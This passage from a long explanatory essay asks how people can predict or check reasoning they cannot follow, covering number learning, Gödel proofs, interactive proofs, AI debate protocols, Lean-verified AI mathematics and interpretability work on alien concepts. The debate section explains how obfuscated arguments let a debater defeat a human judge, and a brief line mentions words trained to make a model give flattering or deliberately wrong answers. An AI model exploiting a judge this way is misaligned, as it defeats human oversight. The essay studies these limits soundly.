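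### Learners who have the words and learners who do not

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In a 2008 study by Michael Frank and colleagues, Pirahã adults could match a row of objects one for one while it was in view, but when the researchers hid the objects, they remembered larger numbers only approximately. The Pirahã have the same kind of minds as people who count, and could learn to count if taught. Their limit is practical, and outside help, such as a list of number words, would remove it.

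How much a list of number words can help other species is less clear. In Japan, the primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa taught a chimpanzee called Ai to match numerals to groups of objects. She eventually learned the numerals up to 9, but never made the leap that children make at around three and a half. Each new numeral took her about as long to learn as the last. Carey takes this to show that Ai had learned a separate fact about each numeral and had not worked out how they were related.

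This could be a limit of chimpanzee minds or a result of the way Ai was taught, since children learn the list before they learn what most of its words mean. Results from a grey parrot called Alex give some reason to suspect the teaching. Alex already used the words for one to six correctly when Irene Pepperberg taught him to name the numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 was more than 6 and 8 was more than 7. In a 2012 paper with Carey, she reported that he could then use the words for groups of seven and eight objects without being trained to. Alex was one bird with decades of training, but his case suggests that a few failed lessons are not enough to conclude that an animal can never acquire a concept.

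Alex and the children knew what the first few words on the list meant before they worked out the others. The visitor's hearers have several of her words and know some of the relations between them, such as that nothing is both flurg and blick. But they do not yet know what any of these words stands for, so they have nothing to generalise from. If they heat the pebbles and find that the flurg ones crack, they will have a first clue, much as a two-year-old does when she discovers that "one" means a single toy. How much further they can get depends on whether they can build her concepts out of their own, which they can find out only by trying.

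## Predicting and checking reasoning one cannot follow

Even if the visitor's hearers never acquire her concepts, they can learn something by watching and questioning her. Similarly, a chess spectator who learned the rules yesterday cannot follow a grandmaster's reasoning but can be almost certain that the grandmaster will beat a club player.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Daniel Dennett calls one way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. We ask what a person, an animal or a machine wants and believes, and expect it to do whatever would then be rational. Dennett's example in *Intentional Systems* (1971) is a chess computer. Its opponent does better to look for the best move and expect the computer to make it than to work out the move from its circuits or program, which would take far too much calculation.

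This advice works only for an opponent who can find the best move. If a spectator could always predict the grandmaster's move, he could play as well as she does by making the moves he predicted. He can't play that well, so he can't always predict her move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls this difficulty Vinge's principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to write about characters smarter than their author. Yudkowsky concludes that people who build a system more capable than themselves must usually approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do.

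The principle rules out only perfect prediction. A beginner can foresee that the grandmaster will recapture when her queen is taken, and he may guess many of her other moves, but he will probably get the winning moves wrong.

He can predict the result much better than the moves. Chess federations give each player a rating based on past results. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, her expected score per game is

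1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

When *d* is 400, this is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. In 100 games, the stronger player should score about 91 points, for example with 86 wins, 10 draws and 4 losses. When *d* is 800, her expected score rises to about 0.99. The formula uses no information about the pieces or the rules, so a person who had never seen a chessboard could use it.

The result is easier to predict than the moves because many different games end in a win for the stronger player, and the spectator doesn't need to know which one he will see. Similarly, a passenger in a foreign city can be confident of reaching the station without knowing where his taxi will turn.

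These predictions depend on what the more capable agent wants. Suppose a father with a rating 400 points above his daughter's decides to let her win. His skill makes his defeat more certain, because he can blunder at the right moment without her noticing. Ratings come from games that both players were presumably trying to win, so they are a poor guide when one of them wants to lose.

The predictor must also understand the goal. Suppose the visitor wants every flurg pebble to have a box to itself. Listeners who can't tell which pebbles are flurg may be sure that she will manage it, but they can't predict which pebbles will end up alone or check afterwards whether she has succeeded. Even when they understand her goal, they can predict little except that she will achieve it, just as a taxi passenger can know that the taxi will reach the station without knowing what the fare will be.

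### Checking a proof about sets with arithmetic

A mathematician can check another's reasoning step by step, sometimes without understanding what it is about. An arithmetician, for example, might understand whole numbers and accept the standard axioms for them but have no concept of an infinite set. A colleague who works in set theory, which has axioms for infinite sets of many sizes, could prove things she cannot.

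In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how a reader could check a proof by using numbers. The reader first gives each symbol a number, then encodes a string of symbols by raising successive primes to those numbers and multiplying the results. A string whose symbols have the numbers 3, 1 and 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. No other combination of prime factors gives 600, so the reader can recover the symbols by factorising it. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so the reader can give a whole proof a number in the same way.

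The rules concern only the shapes of sentences. One of them allows her colleague to write down "B" if he has already written "A" and "if A, then B". She can confirm that he has followed it by comparing strings of symbols. The claim that a given number encodes a set-theoretic proof of a given sentence is therefore a claim about whole numbers, and she can settle it by calculation. The symbol for membership in a set is just another number to her. She is like the girl who applied a table of rules to 0s and 1s, except that she knows her calculation establishes that the axioms of set theory imply the sentence.

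She doesn't yet know that the sentence is true, and she cannot even define what its truth would be. Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose an arithmetical formula applied to the Gödel numbers of all true arithmetical sentences and to no others. One could then construct a sentence L equivalent to "the sentence with number *k* is not true", where *k* is the number of L itself. L would be true exactly if it were not true, which is a contradiction, so there is no such formula.

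Arithmetic cannot define truth for set theory either. Every arithmetical sentence can be translated into set theory, so a definition of truth for set theory would also provide one for arithmetic. Her colleague, using set theory, can define truth for arithmetic but not for the whole language of set theory.

### From a checked proof to a true conclusion

For some conclusions, she needs no general definition of truth. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A mechanical test can settle whether any particular number fits. For example, 10 passes because it is 3 + 7. Suppose her colleague gives her a proof of the conjecture in set theory and she checks every step. She can then reason as follows:

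1. If the conjecture is false, there is an even number *k*, greater than 2, that is not the sum of two primes.
2. She could show this by a finite calculation, trying each prime smaller than *k*.
3. Set theory can reproduce any such calculation, so it proves that *k* is not the sum of two primes.
4. It also proves that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, so it contradicts itself.
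5. Therefore, if set theory is consistent, the conjecture is true.

The argument works for any claim that every number passes some mechanical test. She can follow all of it, since it involves only numbers, calculations and strings of symbols. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to justify the mathematics of the infinite in this way, by proving with elementary means that it was consistent, so that people could rely on it for elementary conclusions.

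Gödel's second incompleteness theorem showed that this would not work. If set theory is consistent, arithmetic cannot prove that it is. The arithmetician therefore has to take set theory's consistency on trust, though she has some evidence for it, because mathematicians have worked with the standard axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

Like the town clerk who closed the bridge to lorries, she reaches a conclusion in her own words from premises she does not grasp. But he had to trust that the visitor's statements were true, while she has to trust only that the axioms do not contradict one another.

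For other kinds of claim, a theory's consistency does not guarantee that what it proves is true. Suppose someone adds to the axioms of arithmetic the axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, the enlarged theory is too, because otherwise arithmetic would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Yet the enlarged theory proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in arithmetic, and no number does. A consistent theory can therefore be wrong when it proves that some number passes a test. The arithmetician can guard against this error by asking for the number and testing it.

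She has no such protection with the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If the claim were false, there would be a last pair, but no calculation about particular numbers would show that it was the last. To believe the claim because set theory proves it, she has to trust that set theory proves only true sentences of this form.

Claims about infinite sets require still more trust. The continuum hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, one can add either the hypothesis or its denial without creating a contradiction. At most one of the two resulting theories can be right about the hypothesis, so a theory's consistency does not show that it is right. The arithmetician also does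 not understand the question, so she could not use the answer if somebody told her.

### Questioning a stronger prover

Some claims have no proof short enough to check line by line. A weaker reasoner may still be able to test such a claim by asking the prover questions that the prover can answer reliably only if the claim is true. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a well-known example in 1986. It concerns graphs, which are dots with lines between some of them.

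Two graphs are isomorphic if one can rename the dots of the first so that exactly the same pairs of dots have lines between them as in the second. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the new names. It is harder to show that they are not. With 30 dots, there are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to assign the names, and the obvious method is to rule them out one at a time. But a checker can test a prover who claims that the graphs are not isomorphic:

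1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its dots at random and shows the prover the result.
3. He tells her which graph she started with.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover always gives the right answer. If they are isomorphic, the renamed graph is equally likely to have come from either, so he can only guess and is right with probability ½. The chance that he guesses correctly 20 times in a row is (½)²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 right answers, the checker has very strong evidence that the graphs are different, though she may not know how they differ.

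The visitor's hearers could try something similar with two pebbles that look identical to them, only one of which she calls flurg. They hide both behind a screen, toss a coin, show her one and ask which it is. Twenty right answers would show that she can tell the pebbles apart. But she might be recognising a tiny scratch that has nothing to do with being flurg. The checker can rule this out with graphs, because random renaming removes everything except the pattern of lines. The hearers can't isolate what makes a pebble flurg, because they don't know what it is.

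Interactive proofs work for far more than questions about graphs. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that a checker with limited time could question an all-powerful prover and check its answers to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Such problems include determining which player can force a win in many complicated board games.

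### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems question each other while a person judges. The systems defend opposite answers, and their developers train each of them to win. Irving and his colleagues hoped that the judge could recognise a false step when an opponent pointed it out, even if she could never have found it herself. They proved that, if both systems play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle the same large class of problems as the checker in Shamir's theorem.

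A long addition shows why an opponent is useful. One system claims to know the total of 1,048,576 numbers in a ledger, and another says the total is wrong. The judge has time to look up only one number. She asks the first system for the total of each half and checks that the two add up to the total it claimed. If the claimed total is wrong, the total for at least one half must also be wrong. The second system picks that half, and the first divides it again in the same way. After 20 divisions only one number is left, and the judge looks it up. If the first system is honest, it wins whichever halves its opponent picks.

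*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) considers how much of a debate a judge has to read. In general, the amount grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. The judge would need about 40 divisions for a ledger of a trillion numbers, compared with about 20 for a million.

In the ledger example, the second system must be able to identify which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what researchers call obfuscated arguments, in which the second system can't do this. Suppose one system claims that a 600-digit number is prime. In support, it splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. The number is the product of two large primes. The opponent can use quick tests to show that the number is not prime without finding a factor. But neither system can find the factors, so the opponent can't identify which range to challenge.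 If it picks one at random, the chance that the range contains the smaller factor is only about one in a thousand. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out, this problem arises when the two debaters are equally powerful but neither has unlimited computing power, which is the realistic case.

An earlier solution, doubly-efficient debate, works for such debaters but covers fewer problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, covers more by giving the two systems different roles. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low.

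With the 600-digit number, the estimator no longer has to find the factor. It can give each range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no divisor, and one of the ranges could still contain a divisor. The prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, because it can't find the factor either.

But the estimator can use the same strategy against an honest prover. Suppose the prover's claim depends on 1,000 smaller claims, all of them true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To win, the prover has to show that a particular claim is certain rather than almost certain, and a debate may not be able to settle such a small difference. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover's success only for stable arguments, which are roughly those whose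 conclusions would not change because of small errors in the estimates.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a measure that computer scientists already used. The simpler version counts the separate groups of claims that would each reverse the conclusion if the judge got every claim in the group wrong. If a conclusion needs all of 100 true claims, there are 100 such groups, each with one claim. If it needs only a majority and 80 of the 100 claims are true, the judge would have to get 30 of the true ones wrong to reverse it, and 80 claims contain only two separate groups of 30. The fractional version also allows the groups to overlap. Debate should therefore work better for a conclusion with many independent pieces of evidence than for one that rests on a long chain of reasoning in which every step has to be correct.

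All these results assume that the judge correctly answers the small question that the debate ends on. The judge in the ledger example can do so because she knows what a number is and can look one up. If a debate about a bridge came down to whether it had a property that humans have no concept of, no human judge could settle it by looking. The theorems also assume that the debaters find good strategies, and training may not produce such debaters. Experiments give some evidence that debate helps certain language models judge other models' answers.

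### The mathematics OpenAI released in October 2026

Every step of a long mathematical proof has to be correct, but computers can check formal proofs without a debate. The AI company OpenAI relied partly on such checks when it released a large collection of new mathematics on 6 October 2026. The collection contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that the company was also publishing versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of such a proof against fixed rules. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean versions.

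Many of the manuscripts are hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her he would have thrown the paper away if he had received it as a journal editor. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable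 but worries about those that nobody has verified in Lean.

A Lean check gives people a good reason to believe a theorem whose proof they cannot follow, provided they understand the theorem. Suppose someone asks for a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes and receives a valid proof of this statement:

For every number *n*, there are primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *n*, that differ by at most 2.

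The proof could be very short, because the statement allows *p* and *q* to be the same prime, and Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would rightly accept it, but only a person who knows what a twin prime is would notice that it proves the wrong thing. Familiar symbols can also mislead. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 4 − 7 is 0.

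Checking the statement can take much less work than checking the proof. One of the manuscripts argues that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the manuscript is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. A reader who understands those nine lines can have good reason to believe the result without reading the manuscript.

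She needs to trust only that Lean's logic is consistent and that the software works properly, not that everything provable in Lean is true. If the zeta function had a zero in the forbidden region, a precise enough calculation could confirm it, so the argument about Goldbach's conjecture applies here too.

Most theorems depend on more definitions. In a complete Lean proof, every new term is defined using earlier ones, so no term is a pure placeholder like "flurg". A reader who lacks a concept can follow the definitions back until she reaches ones she knows, but there may be a great many of them. *MechAlign* (2026) describes a review that used software to trace the definitions behind 201 theorems from 173 of OpenAI's projects and look for mismatches between each theorem's statement and its description. The review compared the theorems mainly with comments in the Lean files rather than with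 the manuscripts, so its findings about the manuscripts still need to be checked against them. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

Some failures are easier to catch. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap in a proof, and *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a project can pass Lean's checks even though its central theorem depends on such a gap. Software can find these gaps, but people may need to understand the mathematics to judge the remaining assumptions. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, gives two examples from attempts to formalise an earlier OpenAI result about distances between points in the plane. In one, an automated system filled the missing parts with structures that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. In the other, the researchers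 completed the proof by assuming its two deepest results.

### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

Even when Lean has verified the right theorem, the written explanation may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor is negative in that range. Their faulty proof uses (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which gives −1 when *x* is 0, while the original expression gives 1. A user gave ChatGPT the faulty proof and asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted this proof, but that did not support the user's argument.

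Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's most famous result, a proof announced in September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. At one point the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of another function than the bound covers. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker and does not verify the written claim. Elsewhere they found a different bound with a different proof. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong.

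Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, people can be confident that solutions to the equations can break down, but to learn why, they have to check the written proof separately or work through the code.

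Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so it means no program can guarantee a faithful translation every time. It does not prevent a mathematician from checking that nine particular lines express the theorem she has in mind.

Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has provided the clearest test so far of whether experts can check a result without following its proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean version of the proof has around a million lines and the written version has 1,147 pages. On 10 November a committee of five physicists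 said they were satisfied, but acknowledged that "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. They spent much of their time on the theorem's formal statement. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They could write those tests because they knew what Yang–Mills theory was. People with no concept of it could have run the same Lean code and received the same confirmation, but they would not have noticed that the first theorem was too weak.

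Experts can also disagree about whether a theorem answers the question people wanted answered. OpenAI described its result as part of the official Yang–Mills problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit objects that the official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes this kind of existence proof unless further results about the theory accompany it. Jaffe is a member of the committee. Running the Lean code again would not settle the matter, because Woit objects to what the theorem establishes, not to its proof.

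## Looking for concepts in AI systems that humans lack

The physicists who checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem could write their own tests because they already had the concepts it uses. But an AI system might reason with a concept that no human has. To show that one does, researchers would need evidence that people lack the concept and that the system uses it, as the visitor uses "flurg" to sort pebbles and draw conclusions. They would also need to find out whether people already half notice the thing but have no word for it, would need lessons to learn the concept, or could not learn it at all.

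### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that plays better than any human and learned entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that the best human players did not yet have. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains the method in detail.

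AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For every position, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. One layer that the researchers examined produces 16,384 of them. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a vector *v*, which gives each activation a weight. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly a position shows the concept. For example, if the only activations were 3, 1 and 0, with weights 0, 2 and 1, the sum would be 0 + 2 + 0 = 2.

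The researchers looked for vectors that could explain why AlphaZero preferred one plan to another. They compared the line of play it chose with worse lines that its search had considered, and required that at every step *t*

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ.

Here *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations *t* moves into the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ for those at the same depth in a worse line. The concept must therefore be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the worse one at every depth. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can meet these conditions, so the researchers took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which sets most of the weights to zero. They used only positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves as best, because they wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

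They then filtered out the concepts that were not teachable. To test a concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They trained this student network on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

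To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network. In the layer with 16,384 activations, the human positions varied in 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's in 8,269. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

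The novelty filter shows that a concept has more to do with the positions AlphaZero reaches than with those people reach. It does not show that people lack the concept, since they may understand ideas that seldom come up in their own games. The teachability filter would have removed any concept that was too hard to learn from examples, though most of the candidates it removed were probably not concepts at all, because a vector that fits only one position contains nothing general to learn. The student was also a neural network of the same design as its teacher, so passing the test did not guarantee that a human could learn the concept. The study could find concepts that people had not yet learned, but it was badly suited to finding concepts that people could never learn.

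The four grandmasters in the study were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives the results as percentages but doesn't match them to named players. The last column below converts the percentages into numbers of puzzles.

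| Player | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 puzzles of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 puzzles of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 puzzles of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 puzzle of 16 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, but one by only a single puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. The main text describes no control group. The researchers could have shown some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, as they did with the student network. If those players had improved as much, the gain would have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style, not from any particular concept. The 2025 version calls the human study "preliminary" and presents it as a proof of concept.

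Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises another objection, that the grandmasters may have failed to calculate far enough rather than lacked a concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, to provoke a black pawn into advancing one square, and then put it where the grandmaster had. Several moves later, White can sacrifice the queen, which leaves White with the better position if the pawn has advanced and a losing one if it has not. A player could understand why one provokes pawns and still not see this far ahead.

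Schut and colleagues say that provoking a pawn in this way is not new, though they think the planned queen sacrifice might be. They suggest that AlphaZero weighs familiar considerations differently, for instance by giving less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space. If so, its play differs from the grandmasters' mainly in how it combines concepts they already have. One could test this by letting players check their calculations with an ordinary chess program. If they then found AlphaZero's moves without any lessons, they already had the concepts.

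### Coining words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without being given names for them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a 2025 paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim of Google DeepMind, proposes coining new words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that people want machines to learn. One reason is that familiar words mislead. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". The label encourages people to assume that the unit responds to whatever they would call sentiment. A label such as "sentimentₘ", with *m* for machine, reminds them that they still have to find out where the machine's concept differs from their own.

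A new word can also be combined with other words in sentences, which a list of activations cannot. Critics of the proposal may object that a longer description in existing words would be enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but compare relying on it to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention one. Their argument is therefore about a practical limit, and gives no reason to think that any machine concept is beyond people willing to listen to a long explanation.

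Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. To teach a word, the researchers added one new embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged. They added "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, to 700 questions and paired these with answers of a particular kind, such as one-sentence answers. Training adjusted the new embedding until the word made Gemma produce answers like these.

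On 100 new questions, Gemma's answers would normally have averaged about 43 sentences, compared with 1.2 in the training examples. The new word closed 98 per cent of that gap, bringing the average to about two sentences. Across seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and deliberately wrong answers, new words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap.

The researchers also asked Gemma what the new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. They checked its descriptions by putting them into the question in place of the word. On average, the longer descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap, and the best one-word synonym closed 39 per cent. One word fully succeeded in making Gemma overuse "like", but Gemma's description of it closed only 32 per cent of the gap. So a model can respond reliably to a word without being able to describe its effect accurately.

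One of Gemma's synonyms for the word that produced one-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The models use the word strangely, but the concept behind it is just brevity, which humans already have.

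Most of the other words also stood for things people can already describe, because people had chosen the examples. One exception was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. Nobody knows how to sort answers in this way without running the stronger model. People can refer to the property through the stronger model, as the researchers with the flashing red light did in the "gloobish" example, but so far the word is a placeholder for them. It may not stand for a single concept, since the stronger model's probabilities could depend on hundreds of small, unrelated preferences.

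A child's number words begin as placeholders too, but she can connect them with small groups of toys. People who coin a word for a machine concept need something similar to start from. Hewitt and colleagues say that new words help only when a concept is just beyond what the learner already understands, and they cite the chess study as an example.

### Alien concepts and the conjecture that few matter

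Hewitt and colleagues call AlphaZero's concepts "alien, but learnable". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses "alien" more strictly. Some concepts that a machine understands and a human interpreter does not may become understandable with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call only the remaining concepts alien, and describe them both as effectively untranslatable and as fundamentally incomprehensible to humans.

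People can sometimes learn a concept that their language has no word for. The Pirahã have no word for "seven", but they could learn what it means. Likewise, a machine concept might have no translation into any human language and still be learnable from examples. Only a concept that people could not learn would permanently limit their understanding of the machine.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to how AI systems based on neural networks behave. They call a strong form of this idea the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and compare it to Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever any other mind can explain. In the strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of systems in a suitable class, and in the weak form they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for either form. They also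 leave it to others to define the class of systems and "most", though they suggest that one might measure how much of the variation in a system's behaviour people can explain.

They take the conjecture seriously because their field depends on it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the processes inside it, and they could not succeed if most of the network's concepts were alien. This gives them a reason to hope that the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence for it. The weak form could also be true and still leave out something important. For example, a bank clerk could explain 99 per cent of the payments from an account without knowing why the largest one was made.

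### Locating a representation without knowing what it means

Researchers need some way to tell whether a network has a concept at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out three conditions, which they take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose the question is whether a chess network represents a king as exposed:

- Information: one can predict from the network's activations whether the king is exposed.
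- Use: if one removes this information from the activations, the network plays worse.
- Misrepresentation: if one copies the relevant pattern into a position where the king is safe, the network tends to treat the king as exposed.

To apply these tests, a researcher has to start with a property she can recognise. She cannot use them to look for an alien concept, because she does not know which positions it applies to.

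Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose starting from the network instead. They use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. They separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. To identify one, researchers find a recurring pattern of activations, work out how to detect it, and show that changing it has consistent effects on what the model does. They can do all this knowing the pattern only by an arbitrary label, such as "pattern 4127". To interpret it, they must say what distinction it stands for. Researchers who have identified a representation but not interpreted it are in much the same position as the visitor's hearers, who could name her thought T and find out some of its consequences without knowing what she was thinking.

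A good candidate for a concept humans lack would be a pattern that researchers can find repeatedly, that affects the model's behaviour, and that nobody can label satisfactorily. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that resolves unexpectedly, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late branch that changes a computer program's result, and a picture whose apparent subject turns out to be part of the background. "Something overturns an expectation" roughly describes what these share, but the model might be using a more exact relation.

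Researchers could test that label by using it to predict which new examples will activate the pattern. If they get 93 out of 100 right, the other seven might be noise, or they might reflect a distinction the label misses, as they did when the visitor's listeners translated "flurg" as "smooth or grey". Researchers could then try better labels and have people practise on examples with feedback. If nobody learned to predict the remaining cases, that would be some evidence that people lack the concept. But it would be hard to tell whether they could never learn it or just hadn't been taught in the right way.

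A pattern that no label fits may also be several familiar concepts mixed together. As Pierucci and colleagues explain, networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. One direction in such a network might respond to both French verbs and pictures of bridges without representing a single concept that covers both. Before claiming to have found a xeno-representation, researchers would have to show that the pattern cannot be broken into parts that people can name.

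Pierucci and colleagues have not yet found a concept that an AI system has and humans lack. Their paper reports no experiment, and they describe their examples as hypothetical. They argue formally instead, applying the cardinality argument to a network's internal states and counting any set of states as a property. If there are infinitely many possible states, most properties have no finite description.

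The paper acknowledges that this does not show which properties a trained model uses, since nearly all of them are arbitrary sets that play no role in its computation. It also notes that a real network has only finitely many states. A network with three switches has 2³ = 8 states and 2⁸ = 256 properties, and one could describe each property by listing the states that have it. With a realistic number of states, such lists would be far too long to read.

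There is also a more direct reason to doubt that the gap between properties and descriptions matters. If a network computes a distinction, its weights and the rule for reading off the result are a finite description of that distinction, so people who have the network already have a description. They may not have one they can understand, and counting properties cannot show whether such a description exists.

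Pierucci and colleagues' better argument is that researchers' methods favor familiar concepts. The most common methods start with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and search the network for something that matches. Even when researchers let an algorithm pick out patterns by itself, they usually judge the result by whether people can label it. So they mostly report familiar concepts, as we would expect whether or not models also have unfamiliar ones. This weakens one argument for thinking that models share our concepts, but it is not evidence that they have others.

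### When two minds must share a concept

There are also theoretical reasons to expect human and machine concepts to overlap. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the same observations but may explain them differently. Each uses a latent variable, a quantity that accounts for the observations without being one of them. Their theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could work out hers.

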